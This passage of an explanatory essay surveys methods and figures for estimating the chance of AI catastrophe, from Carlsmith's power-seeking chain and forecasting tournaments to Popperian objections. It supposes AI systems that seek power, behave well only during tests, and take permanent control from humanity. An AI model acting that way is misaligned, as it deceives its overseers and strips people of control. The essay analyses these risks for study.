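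Critics call this approach "reference-class tennis" because each side keeps answering with its favorite comparison. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the problem to argue against basing policy on such numbers. Freitas-Groff finds the complaint informative but doesn't think it defeats the approach, since some classes are more plausible than others and people can see which comparison they need to reach a high or a low number. That seems right. Someone who says 20% probably has to rely on what humans did to other animals, and a critic can then ask whether hunting and disease have any counterpart in AI. But Freitas-Groff's highest prior is more than 1,600 times his lowest, and he chose the weights for combining the classes partly by intuition.

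He also estimated what share of the resources now available to humans would end up under AI control, and got priors from 5% to 60%. By these comparisons, humans are far more likely to lose control of much of the world than to die out, so two people who accept his method could still give very different probabilities of "catastrophe" if they define it differently.

### Multiplying through a chain of conditions

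A forecaster who finds no good comparison can describe how the catastrophe would come about and estimate each step. For three steps, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

where the vertical bar means "given". The second and third probabilities must assume that the earlier steps have already happened.

In an invented example, a forecaster estimates the chance that self-driving cars kill 100,000 people in a day. She gives a 50% chance that millions of cars run on the same software, and a 10% chance that a faulty or malicious update then reaches all of them at once. Because emergency brakes are reliable, she gives only a 2% chance that they then fail on enough cars to kill 100,000 people. The product is 0.1%. But the 2% is based on how brakes perform on an ordinary day. An attacker who controls every car's software may well control the brakes too. Raising the 2% to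 30% raises the product fifteenfold, to 1.5%.

The best-known chain for AI is in the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. These systems also make plans and understand what gaining power over people would let them do. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

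| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power this way, causing over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
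| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The resulting estimate is about 5%. None of the premises requires a robot, so a system that gained power through business strategy and persuasion would count.

He gives reasons for each figure. He assigns the fifth premise only 40% because a trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and a world that had suffered that much damage might still recover. The third premise is also at 40%, partly because he expects ordinary testing to catch many dangerous systems before anyone uses them. Readers who think AI systems will learn to behave well during tests can raise that number and recalculate the total.

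In May 2022, Carlsmith announced that his overall estimate had risen above 10%. Raising the first five figures to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% would be enough to double the product, and none of those changes is larger than 12 percentage points. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on what he had been thinking about. The 5% is best read as a summary of his views on six questions in April 2021.

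### Does splitting an argument into stages lower the answer?

Some critics think estimates made by multiplying probabilities along a chain of conditions are biased toward low numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, calls this error the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". People are reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100%, so a writer can make almost anything look unlikely by adding steps. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, and twenty give about 1%. People also find it hard to fully assume that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate a later one. And a catastrophe might happen without one of the steps.

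Carlsmith accepts that all of these can happen. He agrees that the product of his probabilities is, strictly speaking, a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two for routes that don't fit his premises. But he argues that some events do need many things to go wrong, and that a forecaster who estimates the conclusion directly may overlook those conditions.

He also redid the argument with three premises, assigned probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak evidence, as he says, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

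*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, by the health economist Bates, reports a better test of whether multiplying the steps of a chain gives a lower estimate. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk to assume that someone builds artificial general intelligence. They gave a probability for each step in a modified version of Carlsmith's chain, and also an overall probability that the AI gets out of control and causes a catastrophe. The average direct answer was 23.2%, while multiplying the average answers for the steps gave 18.7%. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. So the chain gave lower numbers, by about a fifth in the whole group and a quarter among those 14. The survey was small and relied on volunteers, and people who have just answered questions about the steps may adjust their overall answer to match. But an effect of this size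 can't explain why one person says 1% and another says 40%.

### When the inputs are very uncertain

Bates used the same survey to reach a much lower headline figure of 1.6%. He borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no alien civilizations. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for the first step, another's for the second, and so on, then multiplied them. It did this 5,000 times. The 1.6% is approximately the geometric mean of the 5,000 results, which is the 5,000th root of their product. The median, or middle result, was higher but still under 3%.

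A small example shows how one set of answers can produce such different averages. Let a catastrophe require three steps, and let each step have a probability of either 90% or 10%, with nothing to choose between them. There are eight equally likely combinations:

- one in which all three steps are at 90%, with a product of 72.9%
- three with two steps at 90%, each with a product of 8.1%
- three with one step at 90%, each with a product of 0.9%
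- one with no steps at 90%, with a product of 0.1%

The ordinary mean of the eight products is 12.5%, the same as multiplying the average for each step (50% × 50% × 50%). The median, halfway between the fourth and fifth results, is 4.5%, and the geometric mean is 2.7%. One low input makes a product low, and high inputs can't offset it because multiplying by a probability never raises the total. Most of the combinations therefore come out low, and a single very high one raises the ordinary mean.

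The ordinary mean is the right average to use for the probability of catastrophe. If there were 800 planets, 100 for each combination, about 73 planets in the most dangerous group would suffer the catastrophe, along with about 24 in the next three groups combined and 3 in the rest. That makes 100 out of 800, or 12.5%. A person who doesn't know which kind of planet she lives on should bet at 12.5%, and would lose money on average if she offered bets at 2.7%.

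Bates concedes that people could argue about whether 1.6% gives fair betting odds. He cares more about how the results are distributed. About half the simulated worlds have a risk below 3%, and about 5% have a risk of 50% or more. If that is right, finding out which kind of world we live in would be very valuable, because the best policies for low-risk and high-risk worlds would differ. This point is useful and does not depend on the 1.6% estimate being right.

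The method also assumes that the steps are independent, and Bates calls it "incredibly brittle" when they aren't. In the small example, suppose the three steps are either all at 90% or all at 10%, perhaps because they all depend on how hard AI systems are to control. The mean then rises from 12.5% to 36.5%. A respondent who thinks control is hard will tend to give high answers to several questions, and mixing her answers with other people's removes that pattern.

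### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

All these calculations assume that the forecaster set up the problem correctly. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) works out how an estimate changes when the forecaster allows for the possibility that she set it up wrongly. The paper focuses on claims that a disaster is extremely unlikely, such as those in the safety reports on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth.

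Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Either the argument is sound or it isn't, so the catastrophe can happen in two ways that don't overlap:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

By the multiplication rule, each part is a conditional probability times the probability of its condition:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the report is right. Suppose this is one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is seriously flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The case where the report is right adds just under one in a billion to the total probability of catastrophe. The case where it is flawed adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from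 the chance that the report is wrong.

The true flaw rate is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though a mistake can kill. The theory or model may also be wrong even when the arithmetic is right. The researchers who extended the rate for small asteroids to giant ones could have done every calculation correctly and still produced an estimate several times too high or too low.

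Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a flaw in a report could just as easily mean the risk is lower than stated, not higher. But when the stated risk is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower, so nearly any realistic alternative estimate will be higher.

An argument that a robot takeover is impossible, or has a one-in-a-billion chance, would have to be almost certainly right before anyone should adopt its figure. This doesn't mean the true probability is large, because the formula requires a value for P(X | not A), the probability of a takeover if the argument is wrong, but doesn't provide a way to find it.

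For mid-range estimates, the correction can raise or lower the figure. Suppose someone accepts Carlsmith's original 5% but thinks there is a 20% chance that his whole picture of AI is mistaken. If she puts the risk in that case at 1%, her overall estimate falls to 4.2%. If she puts it at 20%, because AI would be dangerous in some way he didn't consider, her estimate rises to 8%. Carlsmith had similar doubts. He felt that detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and he noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. He tried to allow for both in his numbers but found it hard.

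Ord and colleagues add that a second, independent argument reduces the risk of a hidden flaw, much as a second instrument did for the brakes. Fireball records and telescope surveys can provide independent arguments about asteroids, since a mistake in one needn't affect the other. For AI, reference classes and chains of conditions may not be independent, because a forecaster's hunch about what advanced AI will be like can determine both the comparison she chooses and the probabilities she gives to each step.

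## Estimates from tournaments, surveys and forecasting platforms

Many published figures for AI catastrophe come from groups, because combining answers reduces the influence of any one forecaster's hunch. Whoever runs a group forecast has to word the question, find people to answer it, decide whether they may discuss it, and turn their answers into a single number. Each choice can change the result considerably, even if nobody learns anything new about AI.

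The best-known exercise of this kind is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. They estimated risks from AI whether or not robots were involved.

### Wording the question and finding people to answer it

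Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives the two main definitions. In an AI catastrophe, AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. In an AI extinction, it wipes out humanity or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. If machines killed 99.9% of humanity, about 8 million people would survive, so this would be a catastrophe but not an extinction. Several teams gave low estimates for extinction for this reason. One team noted that isolated indigenous groups number about ten thousand people, and others doubted that an AI system would hunt down people who posed no threat to it.

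The format of the answer may affect estimates even more than the definition does. In a separate survey of the public, the Forecasting Research Institute found that estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", than when they answered in percentages. In the comments on the Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader suggested that people are used to hearing percentages about elections and long odds about lotteries, and pick numbers to match. An Institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but guessed, plausibly, that it had probably affected the tournament less, since most of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities.

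Recruitment shaped the results too. In their call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organizers asked applicants about their existing views on existential risk. About 42% of the experts who joined had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Taking part was also a lot of work. One reader of the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers were unusually open to strange ideas. Nobody tested this, but the experts were not a random sample of their fields, and only about 30 AI experts answered the main AI questions.

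### Rewarding forecasts about 2100

An ordinary scoring rule can grade a forecast only after the outcome is known, so the Institute could not use one to pay people in 2022 for forecasts about 2100. For dates after 2030, it used reciprocal scoring. Each forecaster gave her own estimate and also predicted the estimates of the other experts and superforecasters. She scored higher the closer her predictions were to their actual estimates.

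*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, which promotes the method, describes it as challenging top forecasters to predict each other's judgments. The reasoning is that if careful people who study the evidence tend to end up near the truth, anyone who wants to predict their answers should study it carefully too. But a forecaster can also score well by predicting a mistake that everyone else makes.

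Those who scored well in the tournament tended to give lower estimates of risk. The 16 superforecasters in the top fifth of their group gave a median of 0.088% for AI-caused extinction by 2100, about a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. The five AI experts in the top fifth of their group gave 0.24%. But Hadshar notes that superforecasters did better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, so their scores may partly reflect how well they know one another.

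The organizers also paid for persuasive explanations. Forecasters worked first alone and then in teams, which wrote summaries of their arguments. Those who expected a catastrophe mentioned engineered disease, nuclear war and self-replicating nanobots. One team agreed that "slaughterbots", the small killer drones from the 2017 film, could kill every civilian in an area, but pointed out that existing thermobaric bombs could do the same and that defenses against tiny drones were already in development. Another team argued that an AI system would need to control mining, chip supplies and robot manufacturing before it could kill everyone, and that several armies would try to stop it.

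The organizers hoped that experts and superforecasters would converge on good predictions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, but the two groups mostly did not. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views. The format may partly explain this. One participant recalled a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where replies often took more than a week to arrive, by which time the participant had forgotten the original argument.

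### What people believed in 2022, and some later answers

The median AI expert put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe by 2100, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. The relative gap was wider for nearer dates. The median expert gave AI-caused extinction by 2030 a 1 in 5,000 chance, and the median superforecaster gave it a 1 in a million chance.

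The forecasters stopped updating these numbers on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. We therefore can't infer from these 2022 opinions what the same people would say today.

The forecasts also vary enormously, which the medians don't show. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* converts 163 of the tournament's forecasts of AI-caused extinction into annual risks. When these are converted back into total risks up to 2100, the lowest forecast above zero is about 1 in 100 billion, and one in twenty of the nonzero forecasts is below about 1 in a million. A forecast of exactly zero implies that no evidence could ever change the forecaster's mind, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior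 odds, and zero times anything is zero.

The tournament's published confidence intervals are much narrower because they describe how precisely the study measured the median answer. For extinction risk from all causes, the upper limit for superforecasters was only about twice the lower limit. These intervals would shrink if more people took part, even if they disagreed just as much.

The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. It reports that the "concerned" group, all experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the skeptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. A single median for all 22 would probably be far from what most of them believed.

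After the original tournament, the Institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. The median superforecaster then gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100. In the tournament, the same people had given 0.225% for extinction caused by AI, so Hadshar concludes that their estimate more than quadrupled. Some of the increase may come from the wording, because the follow-up did not specify a cause of extinction, and the tournament's superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes at 1%. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%, based on fewer than 25 answers.

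The median expert on the Institute's 2026 panel gave 5% for an AI catastrophe by 2050, assuming rapid progress. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament also gave 5%, without that assumption. Rapid progress ought to raise the risk, so the equal figures suggest that experts have become slightly less worried, but the evidence is weak because the two groups had different members.

Surveys reach far more people than tournaments, but respondents, unlike tournament forecasters, don't usually spend months on their answers or discuss them with people who disagree. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed thousands of AI researchers, who gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 14.4% for human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment caused by AI within 100 years. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high answers.

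### Samotsvety's one in ten

In October 2024, six members of Samotsvety forecast the risk of catastrophes that kill at least a million people in a year. They estimated the risk from AI over the next ten years at 10%, 1%, 40%, 16%, 2% and 35%. The group's combined figure was 9.7%, which it rounded to 10% in its summary. This was lower than its figures for war (23%), natural pandemics (22%) and unlisted causes (21%), but far higher than those for climate change (2.5%) and asteroids (0.02%).

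One member explained how to get to 40%. This person gave a 40% chance that superintelligence would arrive within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths if it did, and a 20% chance if it didn't. The two cases don't overlap, so the calculation is the same as for a safety report that may or may not be sound:

P(million deaths) = 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28 + 0.12 = 0.40

The member who answered 70% would still say 20% if superintelligence had no chance of arriving, because people could misuse weaker AI systems or fight wars with them. The 70% includes wars fought with AI, so armed robots could account for a good part of it. Another member wasn't sure whether wars caused by AI should count.

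A third member started from Metaculus, which at the time gave a 5% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, and suggested that half of such catastrophes would come by 2035. Multiplying the two gives 2.5%, and a death toll of only a million should be more likely than that. Starting from Metaculus is sensible, but it means that Samotsvety's estimate partly depends on Metaculus's, so any agreement between them is weaker evidence.

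### Four ways to combine six answers

Samotsvety's six answers give different totals depending on how someone combines them:

- The arithmetic mean is the sum divided by six: 104 ÷ 6 = 17.3%.
- The median is halfway between the two middle answers, 10% and 16%, which is 13%.
- The geometric mean of the probabilities is the sixth root of their product. In percentages, 10 × 1 × 40 × 16 × 2 × 35 = 448,000, and the sixth root is 8.7%.
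- The geometric mean of the odds uses odds instead: 1/9, 1/99, 2/3, 4/21, 1/49 and 7/13. The sixth root of their product is about 0.108, and converting back to a probability gives 0.108 ÷ 1.108, or 9.7%.

Samotsvety labels its 9.7% AI figure a geometric mean of probabilities, but the introduction to its forecast describes a geometric mean of odds, and only the mean of odds gives 9.7%.

The arithmetic mean is right if one of the six forecasters has the correct probability and there is no way to tell which. Someone in that position should bet at the average, like the person who doesn't know which kind of planet she lives on. High answers affect this average a lot, while differences among low ones hardly change it. If the forecaster who said 1% had said 0.001% instead, the mean would fall only from 17.3% to 17.2%.

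With the geometric mean of odds, that change would cut the result from 9.7% to 3.3%. People who favor this rule think the difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 reflects a large difference in evidence, which the group's estimate should take into account. But the rule also means that anyone who is carelessly confident can shift the estimate a lot. A single answer of exactly zero makes the group's estimate zero, so the analysis of the tournament's forecasts had to leave such answers out.

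The geometric mean of odds also works well with Bayes' rule. Suppose all six forecasters learn something that triples their odds of catastrophe. The geometric mean gives 24% whether they update before or after combining their estimates. The arithmetic mean gives 33% if they update first and 39% if they average first.

The geometric mean of the probabilities themselves is hard to recommend, except as a quick approximation. It gives an 8.7% chance that the million deaths will happen and an 81% chance that they won't. These add up to only about 90%, so a group that bet at both figures could lose money whatever happened, like the forecaster who sold both of her tickets for 90 cents. The problem almost disappears for very small probabilities, since odds of 1 to 9,999 and a probability of 1 in 10,000 are nearly the same number.

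The Institute reports medians for the tournament. One extreme answer has little effect on a median, which is useful when some participants say zero and others may have misread the question. It also means the group's answer would still be 13% if the person who said 40% had said 99%. The Institute found that medians were considerably more accurate than typical individuals' forecasts on the 38 tournament questions that had resolved. This is good evidence for combining answers, though it doesn't show that the median is the best way to combine them for extinction.

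The choice of rule changes Samotsvety's estimate by a factor of two, but the choice of forecasters matters more. The geometric mean of odds would have been 4.4% without the two members who gave the highest answers, and 23% without the two who gave the lowest.

### Open platforms and markets

Anyone can answer a question on Metaculus and revise the answer later. More people can take part than in a group like Samotsvety, but the number who do varies a lot between questions. As of January 2025, 135 people had answered the question about whether an AI malfunction will cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032. Their median estimate was 75% and their mean was 64%.

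Metaculus users answer a chain of questions about larger disasters. In early 2025 their median forecasts were a 33% chance that some catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity this century, and a 40% chance that AI would be the cause if one did. Multiplying these gives about 13%, more than three times the 3.99% that Hadshar quotes from an earlier date. Forecasters disagreed widely on the second question, with a quarter below 15% and another quarter above 75%. Because the 13% is a product of two medians, it may also be a figure that few of them believed.

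Manifold is a prediction market, where people trade mostly with play money and the price serves as the probability. Nobody will be around to collect on a bet that humanity goes extinct, so even a trader who thinks extinction is likely has a reason to bet against it. Yudkowsky tried to get around this with a market on extinction by 2030 that cancels and refunds all trades in 2027. Traders can still profit before then if the price moves in their favor, so in effect they are betting on other people's future opinions. In early 2025 his market stood at 13%, while a similar one without this feature stood at 5%. The difference may come from the incentives, or from Yudkowsky's market attracting people who share his views.

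Thinly traded markets can also produce inconsistent probabilities. Manifold traders simultaneously gave a 55% chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 1,000 people before 2029 and a 56% chance that one would kill at least 10,000. The second can't be more likely than the first. Fewer than 15 people had traded on either question.

### Forecasts about robots

Very few forecasts are specifically about robots. The clearest is the Metaculus question by Wombat, "Will 'slaughterbots' kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict by 2035?" By late 2024, 53 people had answered it, with a median of 68% and a mean of 63%. By October 2025, the median had risen to 80%, with 59 forecasters. That is equivalent to a constant chance of roughly 16% a year over the remaining years.

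This figure is remarkably high given that it excludes wars, where armies are most likely to use autonomous weapons. It counts only attacks by terrorists, criminals and governments acting against their own citizens. But the threshold is low enough that a single attack on a crowded square could meet it, and we could infer little from that about the chance of an attack that kills a million people.

A related question, Metaculus' *When will a G-20 country field fully-autonomous* (2025), asks when a G-20 country will first deploy weapons that can kill without a human decision. In a 2025 copy, its 17 forecasters had a median date of May 2031. They gave a 25% chance that it would happen before late April 2029, a 25% chance that it would happen after July 2037, and a 7.4% chance that it would not happen until after January 2050. By October 2025, the median had moved to April 2031 and the later quartile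 to June 2036.

In October 2025, Metaculus users gave less than a 75% chance that any G-20 country would field fully autonomous lethal weapons by 2035, but, on the slaughterbots question, an 80% chance that such weapons would have killed at least 50 people outside a war. These forecasts seem inconsistent, but both could be right if an armed group builds its own drones before any major army admits to having them, or if the questions define autonomy differently. A simpler explanation is that different people answered the two questions.

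Forecasters on Metaculus doubt that the United States will sign a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons before 2031. In October 2025, the 48 forecasters on *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal* (2021) put the chance at 5%, down from 11% in late 2024.

A forecaster may be right about what robots will do but wrong about how a question resolves. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. military acknowledge using an autonomously operated drone* concerns drones that identify and kill a human target within the next four quarters. It resolves as yes only if someone with authority to speak on the matter acknowledges such a strike, so a secret one wouldn't count. The question's background mentions a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya, which the United Nations reported in 2021 as the first use of a lethal autonomous drone. It is still unclear whether that drone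 was operating on its own or under manual control.

There is also a market on whether autonomous drone swarms will kill over a thousand soldiers by the end of the war in Ukraine. A swarm must include at least five drones acting together, each autonomously, though humans can give the swarm instructions. In September 2024 the price was 23%, apparently with only 13 traders.

The table gives medians, except for Samotsvety's combined estimate and the market price for drone swarms. The first seven rows cover risk from AI by any route, and the last two are about robots.

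| Event | Horizon | Group | Date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | By 2100 | 29 AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | 3% |
| The same | By 2100 | 88 superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | 0.38% |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2050 | 30 AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | 5% |
| The same, assuming rapid AI progress | By 2050 | The Institute's expert panel | 2026 | 5% |
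| AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Within 100 years | AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | 2023 | 5% |
| AI directly kills over a million people in one year | Within ten years | Six Samotsvety members | October 2024 | 9.7% |
| AI malfunction causes 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Before 2032 | 135 Metaculus users | January 2025 | 75% |
| "Slaughterbots" kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict | By 2035 | 59 Metaculus users | October 2025 | 80% |
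| Autonomous drone swarms kill over 1,000 soldiers in Ukraine | By the end of the war | About 13 traders | September 2024 | 23% |

None of these groups estimated the chance that robots will kill a million people. Samotsvety's forecast comes closest, but the group didn't publish an estimate of how often robots would do the killing if AI caused that many deaths, so readers have to assume a share themselves. Assuming a quarter gives a chance of about 2.4% over ten years, and assuming three quarters gives about 7.3%.

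## The Popperian rejection of Bayesian reasoning about catastrophe

Followers of the philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) reject the assumption, shared by all these groups, that a probability is the right kind of answer to give. In November 2024 the podcaster Liron Shapira asked Ben Chugg for his P(doom). Chugg declined because any figure would be a hunch that changed from day to day, and he wouldn't defend it or bet on it. His podcast co-host, Vaden Masrani, said he had a principle against putting numbers on his beliefs, but that he put AI doom in the same category as the Rapture and the Mayan apocalypse.

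Chugg was studying for a doctorate in statistics and machine learning, and Masrani had earned his in a laboratory that worked on Bayesian methods. Both are happy to use Bayes' rule on data, but they reject Bayesian epistemology, which extends the rule to all of a person's beliefs. They prefer Popper's account of knowledge, critical rationalism, in which people guess how the world works, try to show that their guesses are wrong, and keep the ones that survive. On this view, surviving a test doesn't make a theory certain, or even more probable.

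### Why a good theory can be improbable

Popper called everything that follows logically from a statement its content. Suppose an engineer claims that a delivery robot will stop for pedestrians in daylight, and her colleague claims that it will do so in daylight, at night and in snow. The colleague's claim has more content because it rules out more outcomes. It can therefore be refuted in more ways, but it is also less probable. If the robot has an independent 90% chance of stopping as claimed in each condition, the engineer's claim has a probability of 90% and her colleague's about 73%.

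The statement "the robot will stop or it won't" has a probability of 100% but is useless. Masrani told Shapira that anyone who wanted high probability could fill a textbook with such statements. Scientists prefer theories like Einstein's, which covers everything Newton's does and more. Masrani concluded that science aims at low probability and that Bayesians are wrong to aim for high probability.

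But Bayesians try to give each claim the probability that the evidence warrants, not to collect highly probable beliefs, and a bold theory can gain a lot of probability under Bayes' rule. Suppose a theory starts at odds of 1 to 999 and predicts a result that would have only a 1% chance if the theory were false. If the result occurs, the odds rise to 100 to 999, or about 9%. A vague theory compatible with any result gains nothing. Masrani's argument works against someone who chooses theories by their probability alone, which few Bayesians recommend.

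Popper's preference for bold conjectures is also hard to apply to catastrophes. A detailed story in which an AI system seizes three named robot factories in 2031 has a lot of content and is very improbable. Popper might welcome it as a conjecture to test, but officials deciding how to protect a city want to know what will happen, and the story's boldness doesn't help them predict that.

### The Popper–Miller argument

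Popper objected more broadly to induction, or reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. *Critical Rationalism vs. Inductive and Subjective Interpretations of Probability* (2011) describes philosophers of science as frustrated by their repeated failures to justify it. Probability seemed to offer a solution, since evidence that can't prove a theory might still make it more likely. In *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, Popper and Miller (1983) argued that evidence can't give even this kind of support, though they acknowledged that such proofs had been poorly received since David Hume's in 1739.

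Suppose an army receives ten drones. Let *h* be the hypothesis that all ten have a faulty sensor, and let *e* be the evidence that the first one does. Before anyone checks the drones, *h* has a probability of 0.1 and *e* has a probability of 0.5. Because *h* entails *e*, learning *e* raises the probability of *h* by 0.1, to 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2.

Popper and Miller split *h* into two claims, "*h* or *e*" and "*h* or not *e*". Together these are equivalent to *h*, because if both were true and *h* were false, *e* would have to be both true and false. An example with 100 equally likely shipments shows how learning *e* affects each claim. In 10 of them every drone is faulty, in 40 the first is faulty but at least one other is sound, and in 50 the first is sound. Learning *e* eliminates the last 50.

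| Claim | Probability before | Probability after learning *e* | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h* or *e* | 0.5 | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| *h* or not *e* | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| *h* | 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.1 |

The general formulas are:

change in "*h* or *e*" = 1 − P(*h* or *e*)

change in "*h* or not *e*" = −(1 − P(*e*)) × (1 − P(*h* | *e*))

The first can never be negative and the second can never be positive. Here the second is −0.5 × 0.8, or −0.4.

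The claim "*h* or *e*" follows from *e* by logic alone, so *e* makes it certain without any induction. The other claim amounts to "if the first drone is faulty, they all are", and *e* lowers its probability. Popper and Miller regard this second claim as the part of *h* that goes beyond the evidence, because it is exactly what someone would have to add to *e* to get *h*. They conclude that inductive support doesn't exist, because when evidence raises a theory's probability, the whole increase comes from deduction, and the part of the theory that goes beyond the evidence loses support.

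Critics accept the arithmetic but deny that "*h* or not *e*" is the part of *h* that goes beyond *e*. According to *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction*, philosophers have almost uniformly rejected that step. The problem with it is that most of what *h* implies follows from neither part alone. For example, *h* implies that the second drone is faulty, which goes beyond a fact about the first. But this doesn't follow from "if the first drone is faulty, they all are", because that claim is also true whenever the first drone is sound, whether or not the second is faulty. It follows only from the two parts together.

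Evidence can make such a consequence more probable. Suppose the second drone is faulty in all 10 of the worst shipments, in 30 of the next 40, and in 10 of the last 50. The chance that it is faulty is 50% before anyone checks the first drone and 80% (40 out of 50) after the first proves faulty, so the army seems to have learned something about a drone that nobody has examined.

Popper and Miller knew of examples like this and replied in 1987. They accepted the facts but said that nobody had shown positive support without some deductive overlap. In the drone example, "the first is faulty" and "the second is faulty" both imply that at least one of the two is faulty. As *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* points out, this is true but doesn't defend Popper and Miller's account of which part goes beyond the evidence. They also challenged their critics to find a better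 account, and at least two philosophers have tried.

Donald Gillies defended the proof in another way. He argued that the evidence *e* supports "*h* or *e*" purely deductively, so any inductive support must be for the other part, where it is always negative. But suppose *h* is the hypothesis that no drone is faulty, with a probability of 0.2, and *e* is a fault in the first drone, with a probability of 0.5. Finding that fault raises the probability of "*h* or *e*" from 0.7 to 1, so Gillies would have to say that it gives *h* 0.3 of deductive support, even though it refutes *h*.

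Even if Popper and Miller were right, the chance that all the army's drones are faulty would still have risen from 10% to 20%. They dispute only whether that increase counts as inductive support, so a forecaster could accept their argument without changing her bets.

### Discoveries that nobody can foresee

Popper had a separate argument against long-range forecasts. The course of history depends heavily on what people come to know, and nobody can predict what people will later discover, because anyone who could would already have made the discovery. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history.

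David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, develops this in his book The Beginning of Infinity. He calls a conclusion about the future a prediction if it follows from a good explanation, as the date of an eclipse does, and a prophecy if it claims knowledge that nobody can yet have, as a description of the technology of 2100 would. In his example, people in 1900 hadn't thought of nuclear power or the internet at all, so they didn't even consider them unlikely. In Russian roulette, he says, the player knows the possible outcomes and their odds, but nobody can list the possible outcomes for civilization because the ideas that will produce them don't exist yet.

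This is a serious problem for estimates about 2100. A machine takeover would depend on how people build far more capable AI and whether anyone finds a way to control it. Nobody can describe either discovery now. The problem is smaller when the event requires less new knowledge. For example, people could use existing cameras, explosives and software to carry out a drone attack that kills 50 civilians.

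People can also sometimes predict that a discovery will be made without knowing what it will be. A drug company running trials of twenty compounds may reasonably expect at least one to work, though it can't say which. Popper's argument rules out knowing the content of future discoveries, but not having an informed opinion about how likely some of them are.

The argument also counts against optimistic forecasts. Shapira compared the next hundred years to a bridge and asked whether it felt solid or rickety. Masrani called himself an optimist and said he didn't think it would collapse, although he would have answered differently on the worst evening of the Cuban missile crisis. But if nobody can foresee what people will know in 2100, nobody can foresee that they will have learned to control dangerous machines in time. Deutsch's optimism is more careful. He holds that people can solve any problem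 the laws of physics allow them to solve if they find the right knowledge, but this doesn't guarantee that they will find it soon enough.

### Counted asteroids and guessed takeovers

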